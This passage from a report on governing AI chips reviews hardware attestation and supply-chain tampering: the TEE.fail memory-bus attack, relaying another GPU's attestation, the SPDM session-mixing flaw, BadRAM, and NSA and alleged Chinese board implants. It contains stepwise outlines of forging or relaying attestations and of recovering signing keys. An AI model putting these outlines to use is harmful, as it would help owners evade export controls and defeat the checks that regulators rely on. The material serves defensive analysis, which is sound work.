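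Using a flash counter to track firmware versions would also be risky. All three manufacturers' counters return to zero when increased past their maximum, and every old firmware release would then become acceptable again. The researchers reset a Winbond chip's counter this way in about four weeks and the others in about six. Macronix, one of the manufacturers, dismissed the problem because it calculated that reaching the maximum would take 680 years at the minimum update interval. An attacker can update the counter more often than that, but needs the session key to authorise each increase, and a Winbond chip leaks that key.

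Manufacturers also have to decide where to keep the setting that turns a restriction on. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) found that the H100 can store the setting for its confidential computing mode in a memory chip outside the GPU. A customer can detect that this mode is off because the GPU's attestation covers it. But if a governed chip kept its "licence required" setting in the same place without further protection, an owner could turn the requirement off and never request an attestation.

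### TEE.fail and the memory bus

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that reads but does not alter traffic between a server's main processor and its memory modules. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV encrypt the memory of customers' virtual machines.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a memory interposer for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and ordinary soldering equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Their interposer could observe only one of the server's many memory channels, but the attacker also controls the operating system and can place the data they want to read on that channel. TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory, which the newest servers use. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* notes that two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering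 RAM, worked only on the older DDR4 memory.

The researchers exploited the fact that the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can therefore recognise a repeated value without breaking the encryption or knowing what the value is.

This is enough to steal a signing key. To make a signature, Intel's software chooses a secret random number *k* and uses it, a few bits at a time, to pick entries from a table. The researchers worked out what each entry looked like when encrypted, watched which ones the software picked, and so recovered *k*. In the usual elliptic-curve signature scheme, a signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

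s = (h + r·d) ÷ k,

where *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Once *k* is known, anyone can rearrange this to get the key:

d = (s·k − h) ÷ r.

The researchers needed only one signature to steal Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign a server's attestations. They took it from a server that Intel's system listed as fully up to date. With it, they could sign a TDX attestation for any computer, including one with no protection. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, they forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements that still verified at Intel's highest trust level. On AMD's latest server processors, they extracted signing keys from encryption software running inside a protected virtual machine, but didn't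 report taking AMD's own attestation key.

### A genuine report from somebody else's GPU

The stolen Intel key also let the researchers misuse attestations from Nvidia GPUs without breaking into a GPU. An H100's working memory is inside its package, so reaching it is much harder than fitting an interposer to a server's memory module.

Gu and colleagues describe what a verifier checks on an H100. The GPU has a unique identity key in its fuses and signs its report with a second key, which it derives from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia, checks Nvidia's server for revocations, and compares up to 64 measurements with reference values. If all the checks pass, a genuine GPU with approved firmware has signed the report.

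The verifier relies on the main processor to learn which computer the GPU is in, because the GPU's report doesn't prove this. Software in a protected virtual machine sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU, collects its report and passes it on. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running groups of such machines, calls the main processor "the attestation trust anchor" in this arrangement. If the processor's attestation is false, nothing ties the GPU's report to the computer that presents it.

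In outline, an attacker with a stolen Intel key could proceed like this:

1. The verifier sends a random number with its request for a report.
2. The attacker forwards the number to a genuine GPU in another computer, which signs a new report.
3. The attacker forges a TDX attestation for a protected virtual machine and presents the GPU's report with it.
4. The verifier finds that both are valid and trusts the attacker's computer.

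Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They then ran a programming notebook and a front end for a language model with no protection while passing Nvidia's checks.

A valid GPU report therefore shows a regulator that a particular GPU exists and has recently signed something, but not that it is doing the work in question. A regulator that tracks each GPU's identity would at least notice if one GPU appeared to be in two clusters, so an owner who wanted to disguise 1,000 unapproved chips this way would need to borrow reports from 1,000 approved ones.

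### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD both responded that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the research applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, but does not change its earlier statement that such attacks are "out of scope". In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope.

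Nvidia's position is less clear. In an August 2025 white paper, two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and give interposers on the GPU's connection and on DDR memory as examples. They exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks. Nvidia encrypts the GPU's connection, but the white paper leaves protecting the server's memory to the processor makers. Nvidia's goal therefore includes an attack that Intel and AMD, whose processors it depends on, refuse to cover.

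Intel and AMD's exclusion of physical attacks is defensible for an ordinary cloud service, whose customers mainly worry about software attacks, but it makes their processors a poor basis for governing chips.

Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Newer systems check the processor and GPU together. Intel (2026) describes a service that does this for the H100 and B200 GPUs. A 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, aims to let verifiers confirm that the processor, virtual machine and GPUs are cryptographically bound to one another. This should make it harder to combine reports from different computers. But if the main processor supplies the evidence of that binding, an attacker with its key can forge that evidence too.

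Other systems try to verify the hardware's location. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that requires all of a virtual machine's attestations to come from the same internet address, which makes it harder to copy the machine and run it elsewhere. An owner at the approved address could still relay a report from a distant GPU. Chuang and colleagues report that several services are moving towards accepting only processors in known, secure buildings. Rezabek (2026) describes a version in which the cloud company vouches for the hardware's physical integrity, and notes that Microsoft and Google already provide some of the necessary evidence.

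A regulator could accept such a statement from a cloud company that rents chips to a restricted customer and has no reason to help that customer cheat. If the restricted company owns the data centre, the statement would have to come from an independent inspector who has seen the machines.

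## How a server checks its own components: SPDM, DICE and Caliptra

An inspector who opens a server can count its GPUs but can't see which firmware they run. A regulator can check this remotely with a verifier, a program that requests signed reports from the server's parts. In a server with an H100 GPU, a network card and a baseboard management controller (BMC), the verifier has to establish that all three are genuine and run approved firmware. Each part needs a key that depends on its firmware, and a standard called DICE specifies how to derive it. A second standard, SPDM, defines the verifier's requests and the parts' signed replies. Caliptra is an open circuit design that chip makers can build into their chips to hold the key and sign the reports.

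### DICE: a key that depends on the code

AMD's versioned keys depend on the firmware's version number. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, makes the key depend on the firmware's contents instead. Several of the researchers who broke the security of AMD's processors recommended this approach.

Each chip has a unique device secret (UDS) in its fuses. At start-up, read-only code hashes the next piece of code and combines the hash with the UDS to get a new secret. It then blocks access to the UDS until the next restart, passes on the new secret and runs the next piece of code, which repeats the process for the code after it. For a chip with a loader and one main piece of firmware, the secrets are

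C₁ = F(UDS, H(loader))

C₂ = F(C₁, H(firmware)),

where *H* is a hash function and *F* is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from C₂ to C₁ or from C₁ to the UDS. The chip derives a signing key from each secret. If an owner alters the firmware, perhaps to remove a licence check, its key changes:

| What the chip starts | Loader's key | Firmware's key |
|---|---|---|
| Approved loader, approved firmware | K₁ | K₂ |
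| Approved loader, altered firmware | K₁ | A new key |
| Altered loader, approved firmware | A new key | A new key |

In the last row the firmware is the approved version, but its key still changes because C₂ depends on C₁.

The verifier doesn't have the UDS, so it can't compute these keys. Instead, each layer signs a certificate for the next layer's key and includes the hash of the next layer's code. The altered firmware gets a valid certificate containing the wrong hash. It can't use the approved firmware's certificate because it doesn't have K₂.

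DICE records only what the chip loaded, so an attacker who exploits a bug in approved firmware while it runs can use K₂ without changing a hash. If the bug is in the loader, the attacker may get C₁ and can then compute the key for any firmware that this loader could have started. In the worst case, an attacker steals the fused secret itself, as happened with AMD's Milan processors.

### SPDM: certificates, challenges and measurements

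The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) comes from the DMTF, an industry standards group whose members include Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei. One side, the requester, asks questions, and the other, the responder, answers them. On an H100, Nvidia's driver is the requester and a processor on the GPU is the responder. Cremers, Dax and Naska, in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, describe the stages of the protocol, which in outline are:

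1. The two sides agree on a protocol version and on cryptographic methods.
2. The requester collects the part's certificates and checks that they lead back to the manufacturer.
3. The requester sends a random number. The part signs it together with a record of the conversation so far, which proves that the part has the private key.
4. The requester asks for measurements, typically hashes of the firmware and settings, and sends another random number. The part returns the measurements with a signature.
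5. If the two sides need to exchange confidential data or commands, they set up an encrypted session.

Because of the random numbers, an attacker can't record a good answer and replay it later.

The H100 has a chain of five certificates. Gu and colleagues found that only two come from the GPU, and Nvidia's driver supplies the other three, including the root certificate on which the rest depend. The verifier replaces that root with its own copy, because an attacker who had altered the driver could otherwise supply a false root.

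SPDM lets manufacturers decide much of what a measurement contains, and a part may return measurements without a signature. A regulator therefore learns very little from "Supports SPDM" on a data sheet. The regulator would have to specify which firmware and settings the measurements must cover and require signatures on them.

Speed is not much of an obstacle to using SPDM. Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, tested the protocol on simulated devices and found that it added tens of milliseconds to start-up. Encrypting all later traffic to a simulated hard drive added far more overhead, but the H100 has dedicated encryption hardware for its data transfers.

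### An attack that mixed two kinds of session

An SPDM session can start with certificates or a pre-shared key. With certificates, anyone can open a session, and the part normally proves its identity without checking the requester's. The manufacturer gives a pre-shared key to both sides in advance, and each side proves its identity by showing that it has the key.

In their first analysis, published in 2023, Cremers and colleagues modelled each method separately and proved its main security properties. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof or a counterexample. They then combined the methods into one model, and Tamarin found an attack, which Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024), in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, describe:

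1. The attacker opens a session using certificates, without having to prove an identity. Both sides now have the same temporary keys.
2. The attacker sends the message that normally completes a pre-shared-key session, authenticated with those temporary keys.
3. The part doesn't check which kind of session it started. The message matches its temporary keys, so it treats the attacker as someone who knows the pre-shared key.

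The attack worked on the DMTF's reference software and on a separate version written in Rust. The DMTF rated the vulnerability's severity 9.0 out of 10. It released a patch about two months after the report and changed the standard in SPDM 1.3. The part must now record how a session began and reject an ending that doesn't match. Cremers and colleagues proved that the corrected protocol has no attack of this kind, assuming perfect cryptography. The proof doesn't cover programming errors in a particular chip.

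The attack deceives a component about who is sending it requests, so it would not have fooled a verifier that only reads signed measurements. But if a governed chip accepted licences or changes to its settings from anyone with the pre-shared key, an attacker with an interposer could have sent them without knowing the key.

The researchers also warn that manufacturers can add their own commands to SPDM, and that one badly designed command can undo most of the protocol's guarantees. A command to load a compute licence would probably be such an addition, so a regulator would need a separate analysis of it.

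### Caliptra's identity and security versions

Most manufacturers keep the design of their security hardware secret, which makes it hard for a regulator to check. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022 to provide a root of trust whose circuit design and code anyone can read. It goes on the same die as the processor it serves. CHIPS Alliance's specification, *Caliptra*, explains that a reasonably skilled attacker can use an interposer to get past a separate security chip.

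Caliptra takes up little space. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), puts the complete design at 1,640,145 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, or less than 0.01% of the 80 billion in an H100, not counting Caliptra's memory.

Caliptra follows DICE. Its fuses hold the unique device secret (UDS) in scrambled form, and only the hardware can unscramble it. Caliptra derives a permanent factory identity from the UDS, as well as a second identity that the owner can change by burning random bits into spare fuses. Someone who copied the UDS before the sale can't derive the new identity. The spare fuses have only two slots for these random bits. An exporter could fill both before shipping a governed chip and register the resulting identity with the regulator, but this would not help if a thief copied the fuses afterward.

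Caliptra's read-only code then certifies the first piece of updatable firmware. The certificate contains that firmware's hash and two security version numbers, one from the firmware and one from the fuses. The fuse number is the chip's anti-rollback minimum. Read-only code produces the certificate, so a flaw in a firmware release can't make this number wrong. The certificate also contains a hash that depends on whether someone has burned the fuse that turns off rollback protection.

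Caliptra also requires both the manufacturer and the chip's owner to sign its firmware, and fuses can fix the owner's key permanently. On a governed chip, the regulator's key could be used instead of the owner's, so a thief with only the manufacturer's key could not replace Caliptra's firmware. The rest of the chip's firmware would need similar protection.

In some configurations, other parts of the chip hash their own firmware and give Caliptra the result to sign. If their code supplies a false hash, Caliptra signs it. The specification lists this threat, but its table of mitigations includes none for it. The specification also excludes attacks that require removing the package lid, so it would not cover the laser attack on the RP2350.

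At the factory, an attacker between Caliptra and the manufacturer's certificate system could submit a different key and get a certificate for it. Caliptra 2.0 added a code to the certificate request so that the manufacturer can detect a substitution.

### Caliptra's releases and adoption

In May 2026, the newest version listed on CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* was 2.1, from October 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2026) scheduled talks for a conference this October on version 2.2, which can load firmware over USB.

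Every version on the release list, from 1.0 to 2.1, has a security version number of 0. The OSV vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-11835* records a flaw in the 2.1 software and its fix. The list may not show the numbers of later patches, but if a chip maker adopted that fix without raising the number, its chips would still accept the flawed release.

Establishing which chips contain Caliptra is much harder. In an early article, *Caliptra*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it from all their data-centre chip suppliers. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" but names no chips. Neither source shows that Caliptra is in any AI accelerator on sale or announced, and the fact that Nvidia is a founder doesn't prove that its GPUs contain it. A regulator could ask a chip's manufacturer for a sample certificate chain, which would show whether the chip uses Caliptra's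 identities.

### What the checks catch and miss

The three designs catch ordinary tampering with firmware, but several attacks produce a report that looks perfectly good:

| What happens | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| The owner alters the firmware | The hash doesn't match an approved value |
| A technician fits a blank replacement part | The part has no certificate from the manufacturer |
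| The owner runs a revoked version | The security version is below the verifier's minimum |
| An attacker alters a part that has no key | Nothing, because the part doesn't sign anything |
| An attacker relays answers from a genuine part elsewhere | A valid report |
| Someone adds a hardware trojan but leaves the firmware alone | A valid report |
| A dishonest maker approves firmware with a backdoor | A valid report that matches the approved values |

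The first three results help only if the verifier acts on them, and the third also requires an up-to-date minimum.

The TEE.fail attack exploited relaying to present borrowed GPU reports. A firmware hash also can't reveal a hardware trojan, because the trojan is a change to the circuits. A later section covers chip inspection and factory accreditation, which may help against trojans.

The verifier also needs a record of which parts should respond. A part that doesn't respond may have been tampered with, or the manufacturer may have sold the board without its external root of trust, as Nvidia did with some Ampere models.

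### BadRAM: a memory module that misreported its size

Each memory module in a server has a small chip that stores the module's size and other details. The processor reads this chip at start-up and cannot check that the details are true. In December 2024, researchers from KU Leuven, the University of Lübeck and the University of Birmingham disclosed BadRAM, an attack that rewrites the stored size.

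If a 32 GB module reports 64 GB, the processor uses an extra address bit that the module ignores, so two addresses lead to the same place in memory. AMD's SEV-SNP, the newest version of the protection described earlier, is meant to stop a cloud company from changing a customer's memory, but the processor protects only the customer's own address. An attacker can reach the same data through the second address, which the processor treats as separate memory.

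The data is still encrypted, but the attacker can save a copy and restore it later. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker can also alter the table in which the processor records who owns each part of memory. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke) reports that the attack defeats SEV-SNP's attestation, costs about $10 and needs physical access to the memory module only once. Because the processor and its keys are genuine, the customer receives a false attestation report with a valid signature.

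AMD rated the vulnerability 5.3 out of 10. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists Milan and Genoa among the affected processors and recommends memory modules that lock their stored details. AMD also released firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at start-up and, if it finds none, records that in the attestation report. A verifier can refuse reports without that entry. Intel's TDX already performed a similar check.

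The startup check catches a memory module that misreports its size, but in 2025 the researchers presented a $50 DDR4 interposer that begins to create duplicate addresses only after the check has finished. De Meulemeester and Wilke name stronger encryption and tighter integration of the memory as more fundamental defences, though Intel, AMD and Arm had all given up the stronger encryption. The H100's working memory is already inside its package, so BadRAM threatens the server's main processor more than the GPU.

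### Platform certificates

A verifier might notice a swapped part more easily if it knew which parts the factory had installed. A platform certificate is a signed list of those parts, with details such as each part's maker, model and serial number. It also identifies the server's TPM, so nobody can use the certificate for a different server. When the server arrives, the buyer runs software that lists the installed parts and compares them with the certificate.

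The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried this with several computer makers and published the results in 2022 as *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34). The trial used laptops, desktops and servers, and covered making the record at the factory, checking it on delivery and checking it again during use. NIST wrote the guide for organisations that want to detect tampering with their own equipment, but the owner of a governed chip may be the one who tampered with it.

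That difference matters because software can often read only what a part reports about itself. If a part has no key, an attacker can copy the original's serial number onto a replacement. BadRAM doesn't require a replacement, since the attacker can change the size the memory module reports and leave its serial number unchanged.

Repairs complicate the record further, because someone has to sign an update to it whenever a technician replaces a failed network card. Letting owners sign these updates would allow a dishonest owner to approve a swap, but every repair would have to wait if only the manufacturer could sign. A regulator could let owners sign for ordinary parts and require the manufacturer's signature for GPUs and security chips.

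### Who supplies the correct answers

A verifier compares a part's measurements with reference measurements, which normally come from the manufacturer. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier for an H100 reads the driver and firmware versions from the GPU's report, downloads the matching reference values from Nvidia, and checks Nvidia's signature on them before comparing.

This check works well when an outsider has altered the firmware, but it doesn't protect against Nvidia itself. If Nvidia added a backdoor to a release, or a government forced it to, Nvidia would publish reference values for that release and the check would pass. It would also pass after an oversight like driver 470.05, since the released file and its reference values would both be genuine.

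A regulator could reduce this dependence by building the firmware from source code and comparing the hashes. This is at least possible for Caliptra, because its code is public. Most of the software inside Nvidia's GPUs is secret, and a regulator would need Nvidia's permission to inspect it.

Engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense have proposed a public log for BMC firmware. New entries could be added, but a manufacturer could not quietly replace an old one. BMC firmware now usually comes as one large signed file, which the verifier can measure only as a whole. Under the proposal, each software package in the file would have its own log entry and measurement. Outsiders could then see which packages had changed between releases, though the log would not show whether a change was malicious.

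### What Nvidia's servers attest in 2026

Nvidia's attestation now reaches well beyond the GPU. The 2026 edition of Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists three generations of ConnectX network cards, the BlueField-3 card, a switch chip and external roots of trust as supporting SPDM. Coverage still depends on the component:

| Component | What it can attest |
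|---|---|
| Main processor | The protected virtual machine, using Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP |
| H100, H200 and B200 GPUs | Identity, firmware and security settings |
| NVSwitch chips in eight-GPU H100 and H200 servers | Their configuration, in a mode called Protected PCIe |
| NVLink6 switch chip | Identity and firmware |
| ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards | Identity and firmware |
| BlueField-3 network card | Its processor and network firmware in one report, its own BMC in another |
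| The server's main BMC | Its firmware, if the server maker has fitted an external root of trust that measures it |
| Memory modules, voltage regulators and clock sources | Not on Nvidia's list |

BlueField-3 is a network card with its own processor and its own BMC. Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* explains that a security processor inside the main chip reports on the card's processor and network functions, while an external root of trust reports on the card's BMC. A verifier that requests only the security processor's report would miss altered BMC firmware. The card uses DICE. According to Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, the factory writes one certificate into protected memory, and the card generates others each time it starts. Owners can add their own certificates, and a regulator could perhaps use this feature to enrol a card under its own authority.

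Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that these networking parts use SPDM 1.1. Cremers and colleagues found the flaw in that version, among others, but the parts aren't necessarily vulnerable. The attack works only on parts that support both certificates and pre-shared keys, and Nvidia may have fixed its software without moving to a newer version of the standard.

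Whether a customer can attest several GPUs as a group depends on the GPU generation. Protected PCIe mode allows this for eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches between them. As of its August 2025 release notes, Nvidia supported the mode only on Hopper (Nvidia, 2025). A protected virtual machine on Blackwell could use just one GPU, a limit Nvidia called temporary. The same notes give minimum firmware versions for the H800 and H20, two chips Nvidia designed for sale to China under US export rules. At least some of the chips a regulator would most want to check can therefore already produce an attestation.

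Nothing in this system forces the owner to request attestation. In the full confidential computing mode, the driver won't run work until either Nvidia's attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready, so an owner can skip the check and mark it by hand. In developer mode, the GPU starts out marked as ready, so it accepts work even though its attestation fails.

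## Intercepted shipments and board implants: from the NSA catalogue to the Supermicro allegations

Attestation can show a buyer that a server's GPU runs approved firmware, but it can't reveal a part that has no cryptographic key, or a circuit that somebody soldered on during shipping. The best evidence of such tampering comes from leaked documents of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which used it to spy on foreign networks. Claims that China did the same to American companies rest on much weaker evidence.

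### What the NSA documents describe

NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter article, describes interdiction from the agency's side. The NSA intercepts servers and routers on their way to a target and takes them to a secret location. Staff from its hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, install a "beacon", an implant that later contacts the agency over the network. They then repackage the equipment and put it back in transit. The article, written by a manager whose name is redacted, ranks these operations among the unit's most productive.

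One intercepted device was bound for Syria's state telephone company. Its beacon called back after several months. The analysts knew that the device would carry internet traffic, but they then learned that the mobile network used the same equipment. This let the NSA collect records of who called whom and from where, and eventually the content of some calls. A buyer watching the device for odd traffic in its first weeks might have seen none, although the delay may only mean that it was sitting in a warehouse.

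The newsletter includes photographs of staff opening a package. Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, identifies it as a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company offered to ship to decoy addresses. Decoy addresses would hide a customer from an agency that selects packages by their labels, but not from one that can read Cisco's order records. Cisco pointed out in its *Customer Recommendations* that the document named no specific Cisco products and disclosed no new vulnerability. The text doesn't identify the maker of the Syrian device either.

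The German magazine Der Spiegel had already reported on the interceptions in *Inside TAO-Tailored Access Operations* (2013). It also published 49 pages of a catalogue from which the hacking unit could order tools. These pages, NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008), list implants for servers, firewalls, phones and cables, most with a price:

| Code name | Target | Method | Listed price |
|---|---|---|---|
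| DEITYBOUNCE | Dell PowerEdge servers | Altered start-up firmware that runs the agency's installer | $0 |
| IRONCHEF | An HP ProLiant server | Altered start-up firmware plus an added circuit with a radio | $0 |
| JETPLOW | Cisco PIX and ASA firewalls | Altered firmware that changes the operating system at each start | $0 |
| GODSURGE | Dell PowerEdge servers | An added circuit on the debugging port | $500, with installation |
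| COTTONMOUTH-I | Computers with a USB port | A tiny computer and radio inside a USB plug | $1,015,000 for 50, or $20,300 each |

A price of $0 probably means that the hacking unit could copy existing software for free. It can't be the full cost, because IRONCHEF also needs a hardware implant and somebody has to intercept the shipment. The labour could be modest, though. A person with no technical training could install DEITYBOUNCE, for example, from a USB stick.

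IRONCHEF shows why the NSA sometimes wanted both firmware and hardware. If the owner deleted the spying software, the agency could reach the server by radio, work out why the software had gone, and reinstall it. Other tools relied on firmware alone. One for Juniper routers could survive a new operating system and even a new memory card, because the altered code was in the start-up firmware. The agency could install JETPLOW remotely, without intercepting the shipment, on a firewall that already ran another of its implants. By June 2008 JETPLOW had been "widely deployed". Even when the NSA could open the box, it often chose to alter the firmware, because this leaves no extra part on the board.

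Buying from a non-American company offered no clear protection. The catalogue includes implants for Huawei firewalls and routers, and mentions a joint NSA and CIA effort against Huawei's network equipment.

Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked the catalogue. The catalogue gained some support in 2016, when a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools with matching code names. There is less evidence for the hardware it describes. LevelBlue's *Detecting A Surveillance State*, an undated guide from a security firm, says that nobody had yet come forward with an implant found in a computer. It suggests opening the case and looking for an unexpected card or something attached to the debugging port. This inspection requires knowing what the board should look like, and finding an implant might not be enough to identify its maker. According to The Register (2013), GODSURGE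 used ordinary commercial parts that nobody could trace directly to the NSA.

The documents therefore show that a state intercepted and altered equipment and had a range of implants ready to use, but not how many shipments it altered or how often buyers noticed.

### Bloomberg's allegations about Supermicro

Supermicro is a Californian server maker that uses contractors in China to build many of its boards. On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek alleged in *The Big Hack* that Chinese agents had hidden a chip about the size of a grain of rice on some of these boards. The chip supposedly had access to the server's BMC, could change the code the server ran, and let the attackers in over the internet. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, agents working for the Chinese military had used bribery, threats and subterfuge to get the chips into the supply chain.

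The alleged Supermicro operation would have differed from the NSA's in how it reached its targets. An agency that intercepts a package can choose its target by the address. Someone who alters boards at a factory may not know where each one will go, so they have to alter many boards or learn which production run a particular customer will receive.

Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed people as confirming parts of its account. The sourcing varied from claim to claim. In an excerpt in HSToday, one official said the operation had affected almost 30 companies, while three senior people at Apple said the company had found malicious chips in 2015. According to MacRumors' *NSA Senior Advisor Latest to Question Report Claiming China Hacked Apple's Former Server Supplier* (2018), Apple had supposedly noticed odd network activity and firmware problems, and two of the insiders said Apple told the FBI.

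Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story in detail. Supermicro (2018) said that it had never found a malicious chip and that no customer had reported one. It also quoted Amazon's security chief as saying that Amazon had never found modified hardware in Supermicro boards, including those used by Elemental, a video company that Amazon bought in 2015. Apple guessed that the reporters had confused their story with a 2016 incident, in which Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a lab and concluded that the infection was accidental.

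Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress, where a false statement could have had serious legal consequences. In the letter, quoted in iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018), Apple said its security tools constantly looked for this kind of outbound traffic and had found none. This is decent evidence, because the alleged chip had to contact its operators to be useful, but it isn't conclusive. The Syrian beacon apparently stayed quiet for months, and a skilled attacker would disguise the traffic.

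Government agencies also backed the companies, but in careful language. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre each said they had "no reason to doubt" the denials, as CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reported. ITPro noted that these statements did not categorically rule out an attack. Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the NSA, went further, telling an audience that he and his colleagues were "just befuddled" by the story. The FBI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

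Five days after the first story, Bloomberg published a claim from a named source, Yossi Appleboum, who ran a hardware security company. He said his firm had found an implant in the network connector of a Supermicro server at an American telecommunications company, but he did not name the customer or release the hardware. The NSA catalogue contains a similar device, FIREWALK, which fits inside a network connector and cost $537,000 for 50 units. Its existence makes Appleboum's account technically believable, but does not show whether anyone installed such an implant, or who might have done so.

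In February 2021 Bloomberg published a second article, *The Long Hack*. It alleged that the Pentagon had found Supermicro servers sending information to China in 2010, that attackers had reached Intel in 2014 through a Supermicro firmware update, and that the FBI had spent years investigating the company's products. The sourcing was better than in 2018. Bloomberg cited more than 50 people and named several, including a former security chief at the chip company Altera who recalled an official briefing about added chips. However, hearing about an altered board in a briefing is weaker evidence than examining one. Supermicro rejected the article as a "mishmash" of inaccurate claims.

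### The audit and the missing chip

Supermicro hired the investigations firm Nardello & Co. to test its boards. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that the firm had found no malicious hardware in a sample of older and current boards, including the type shown in Bloomberg's article and some of the boards sold to Apple and Amazon. Supermicro didn't publish the full report.

The value of such an audit depends on how many boards the attackers altered. If a fraction *f* of the boards contain an implant, and the auditor tests *n* at random with a method that always finds it, the chance of missing every altered board is

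(1 − f)^n.

Suppose attackers had altered 100 boards in a batch of 30,000, roughly the number of servers Apple had planned to order. An auditor who tested 300 boards at random would have a 37% chance of missing every altered one, and would need to test about 900 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Nardello's result is therefore good evidence against an implant on a large share of Supermicro's boards, but weaker evidence against one aimed at a few customers.

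The lack of an altered board is harder to explain. If almost 30 companies had received them, independent laboratories should have had many chances to obtain one, yet no outside researcher has published an examination. By October 2019 no follow-up had confirmed the central claim, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *Invisible Hardware Hacks Allowing Full Remote Access Cost Pennies*. Bloomberg did not produce a board in its 2021 article either. Investigators may have kept the evidence secret, which would also explain some of the careful official wording. But the simplest explanation is that Bloomberg's claim about Apple and Amazon was wrong, perhaps because its sources had mixed up firmware incidents, briefings about possible attacks and real discoveries.

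### Whether such a chip would work

SecurityWeek reported at the time that many experts thought attackers could build the alleged chip. Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, tested the idea on a Supermicro board and presented the results at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2018.

Hudson's implant replaced a small component on the line carrying data from the flash memory to the BMC. The implant changed some of the firmware as it passed through, and the BMC ran Hudson's commands. The contents of the flash memory stayed the same, so someone who removed the memory chip and read it would have found nothing wrong.

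From its position, the implant could also read only one of the several lines between the two chips, so it had to infer which part of the firmware was passing. It couldn't make arbitrary changes either, so Hudson had to find places where the changes it could make were useful. The prototype used a general-purpose programmable chip, and an attacker who wanted something as small as a grain of rice would probably need a custom design. A BMC that checked the firmware's signature after loading it into its own memory would have detected the alteration. But if the BMC checked one copy and then read the flash again to run it, an implant could supply the genuine firmware for the check and the altered firmware for the second read.

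Monta Elkins, another security researcher, produced a cheaper version in 2019. He soldered a chip about 5 mm across, costing around $2, to the board of a Cisco ASA 5505 firewall. He spent less than $200 in total, including equipment. When the firewall started, the chip posed as an administrator at its maintenance port, used the password recovery function and created a new account for the attacker. The JETPLOW page also lists the ASA 5505, so the NSA had a way into the same product without adding hardware.

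Elkins's attack depended on a feature of that firewall, and another product would need a different method. Anyone who opened the case could see the chip, although an ordinary network administrator would have had little reason to notice it among the other components. Neither demonstration supports Bloomberg's account, but they show that the cost of a chip isn't much of an obstacle and that most of the difficulty lies in getting access to the right boards and keeping the implant secret.

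Altered firmware can achieve much of what the alleged chip was supposed to do. In January 2025 Supermicro fixed a flaw, reported by Nvidia's security researchers, that let an attacker install altered firmware on its BMCs. In September the firmware security company Binarly disclosed a way around that fix and a second flaw of the same kind. The firmware check relied on a list of regions to verify, which was stored inside the firmware file. An attacker could change the list so that the BMC checked a genuine copy of the code in one place and ran altered code from another. According to Binarly, the second flaw also defeated the BMC's hardware root of trust.

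Supermicro released new firmware and said it knew of no attacks using the flaws. An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC, which is a barrier for an outsider but not for the server's owner. If the BMC accepts older releases, the owner can also reintroduce the flaws by installing one.

| | Chip added to the board | Altered BMC firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Physical, to each board | Administrator access, possibly over a network |
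| Cost of each further server | Parts and a technician's time | Almost nothing |
| What an inspector could find | An unexplained component | Flash contents that don't match the genuine release |
| Effect of reinstalling the firmware | The chip stays | Removes it, unless the altered code fakes the update |

An attacker who can compromise a board's firmware has little reason to implant a chip. Stronger firmware defences make an implant more attractive, so better secure boot may push capable attackers back towards hardware.

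### The pagers in Lebanon

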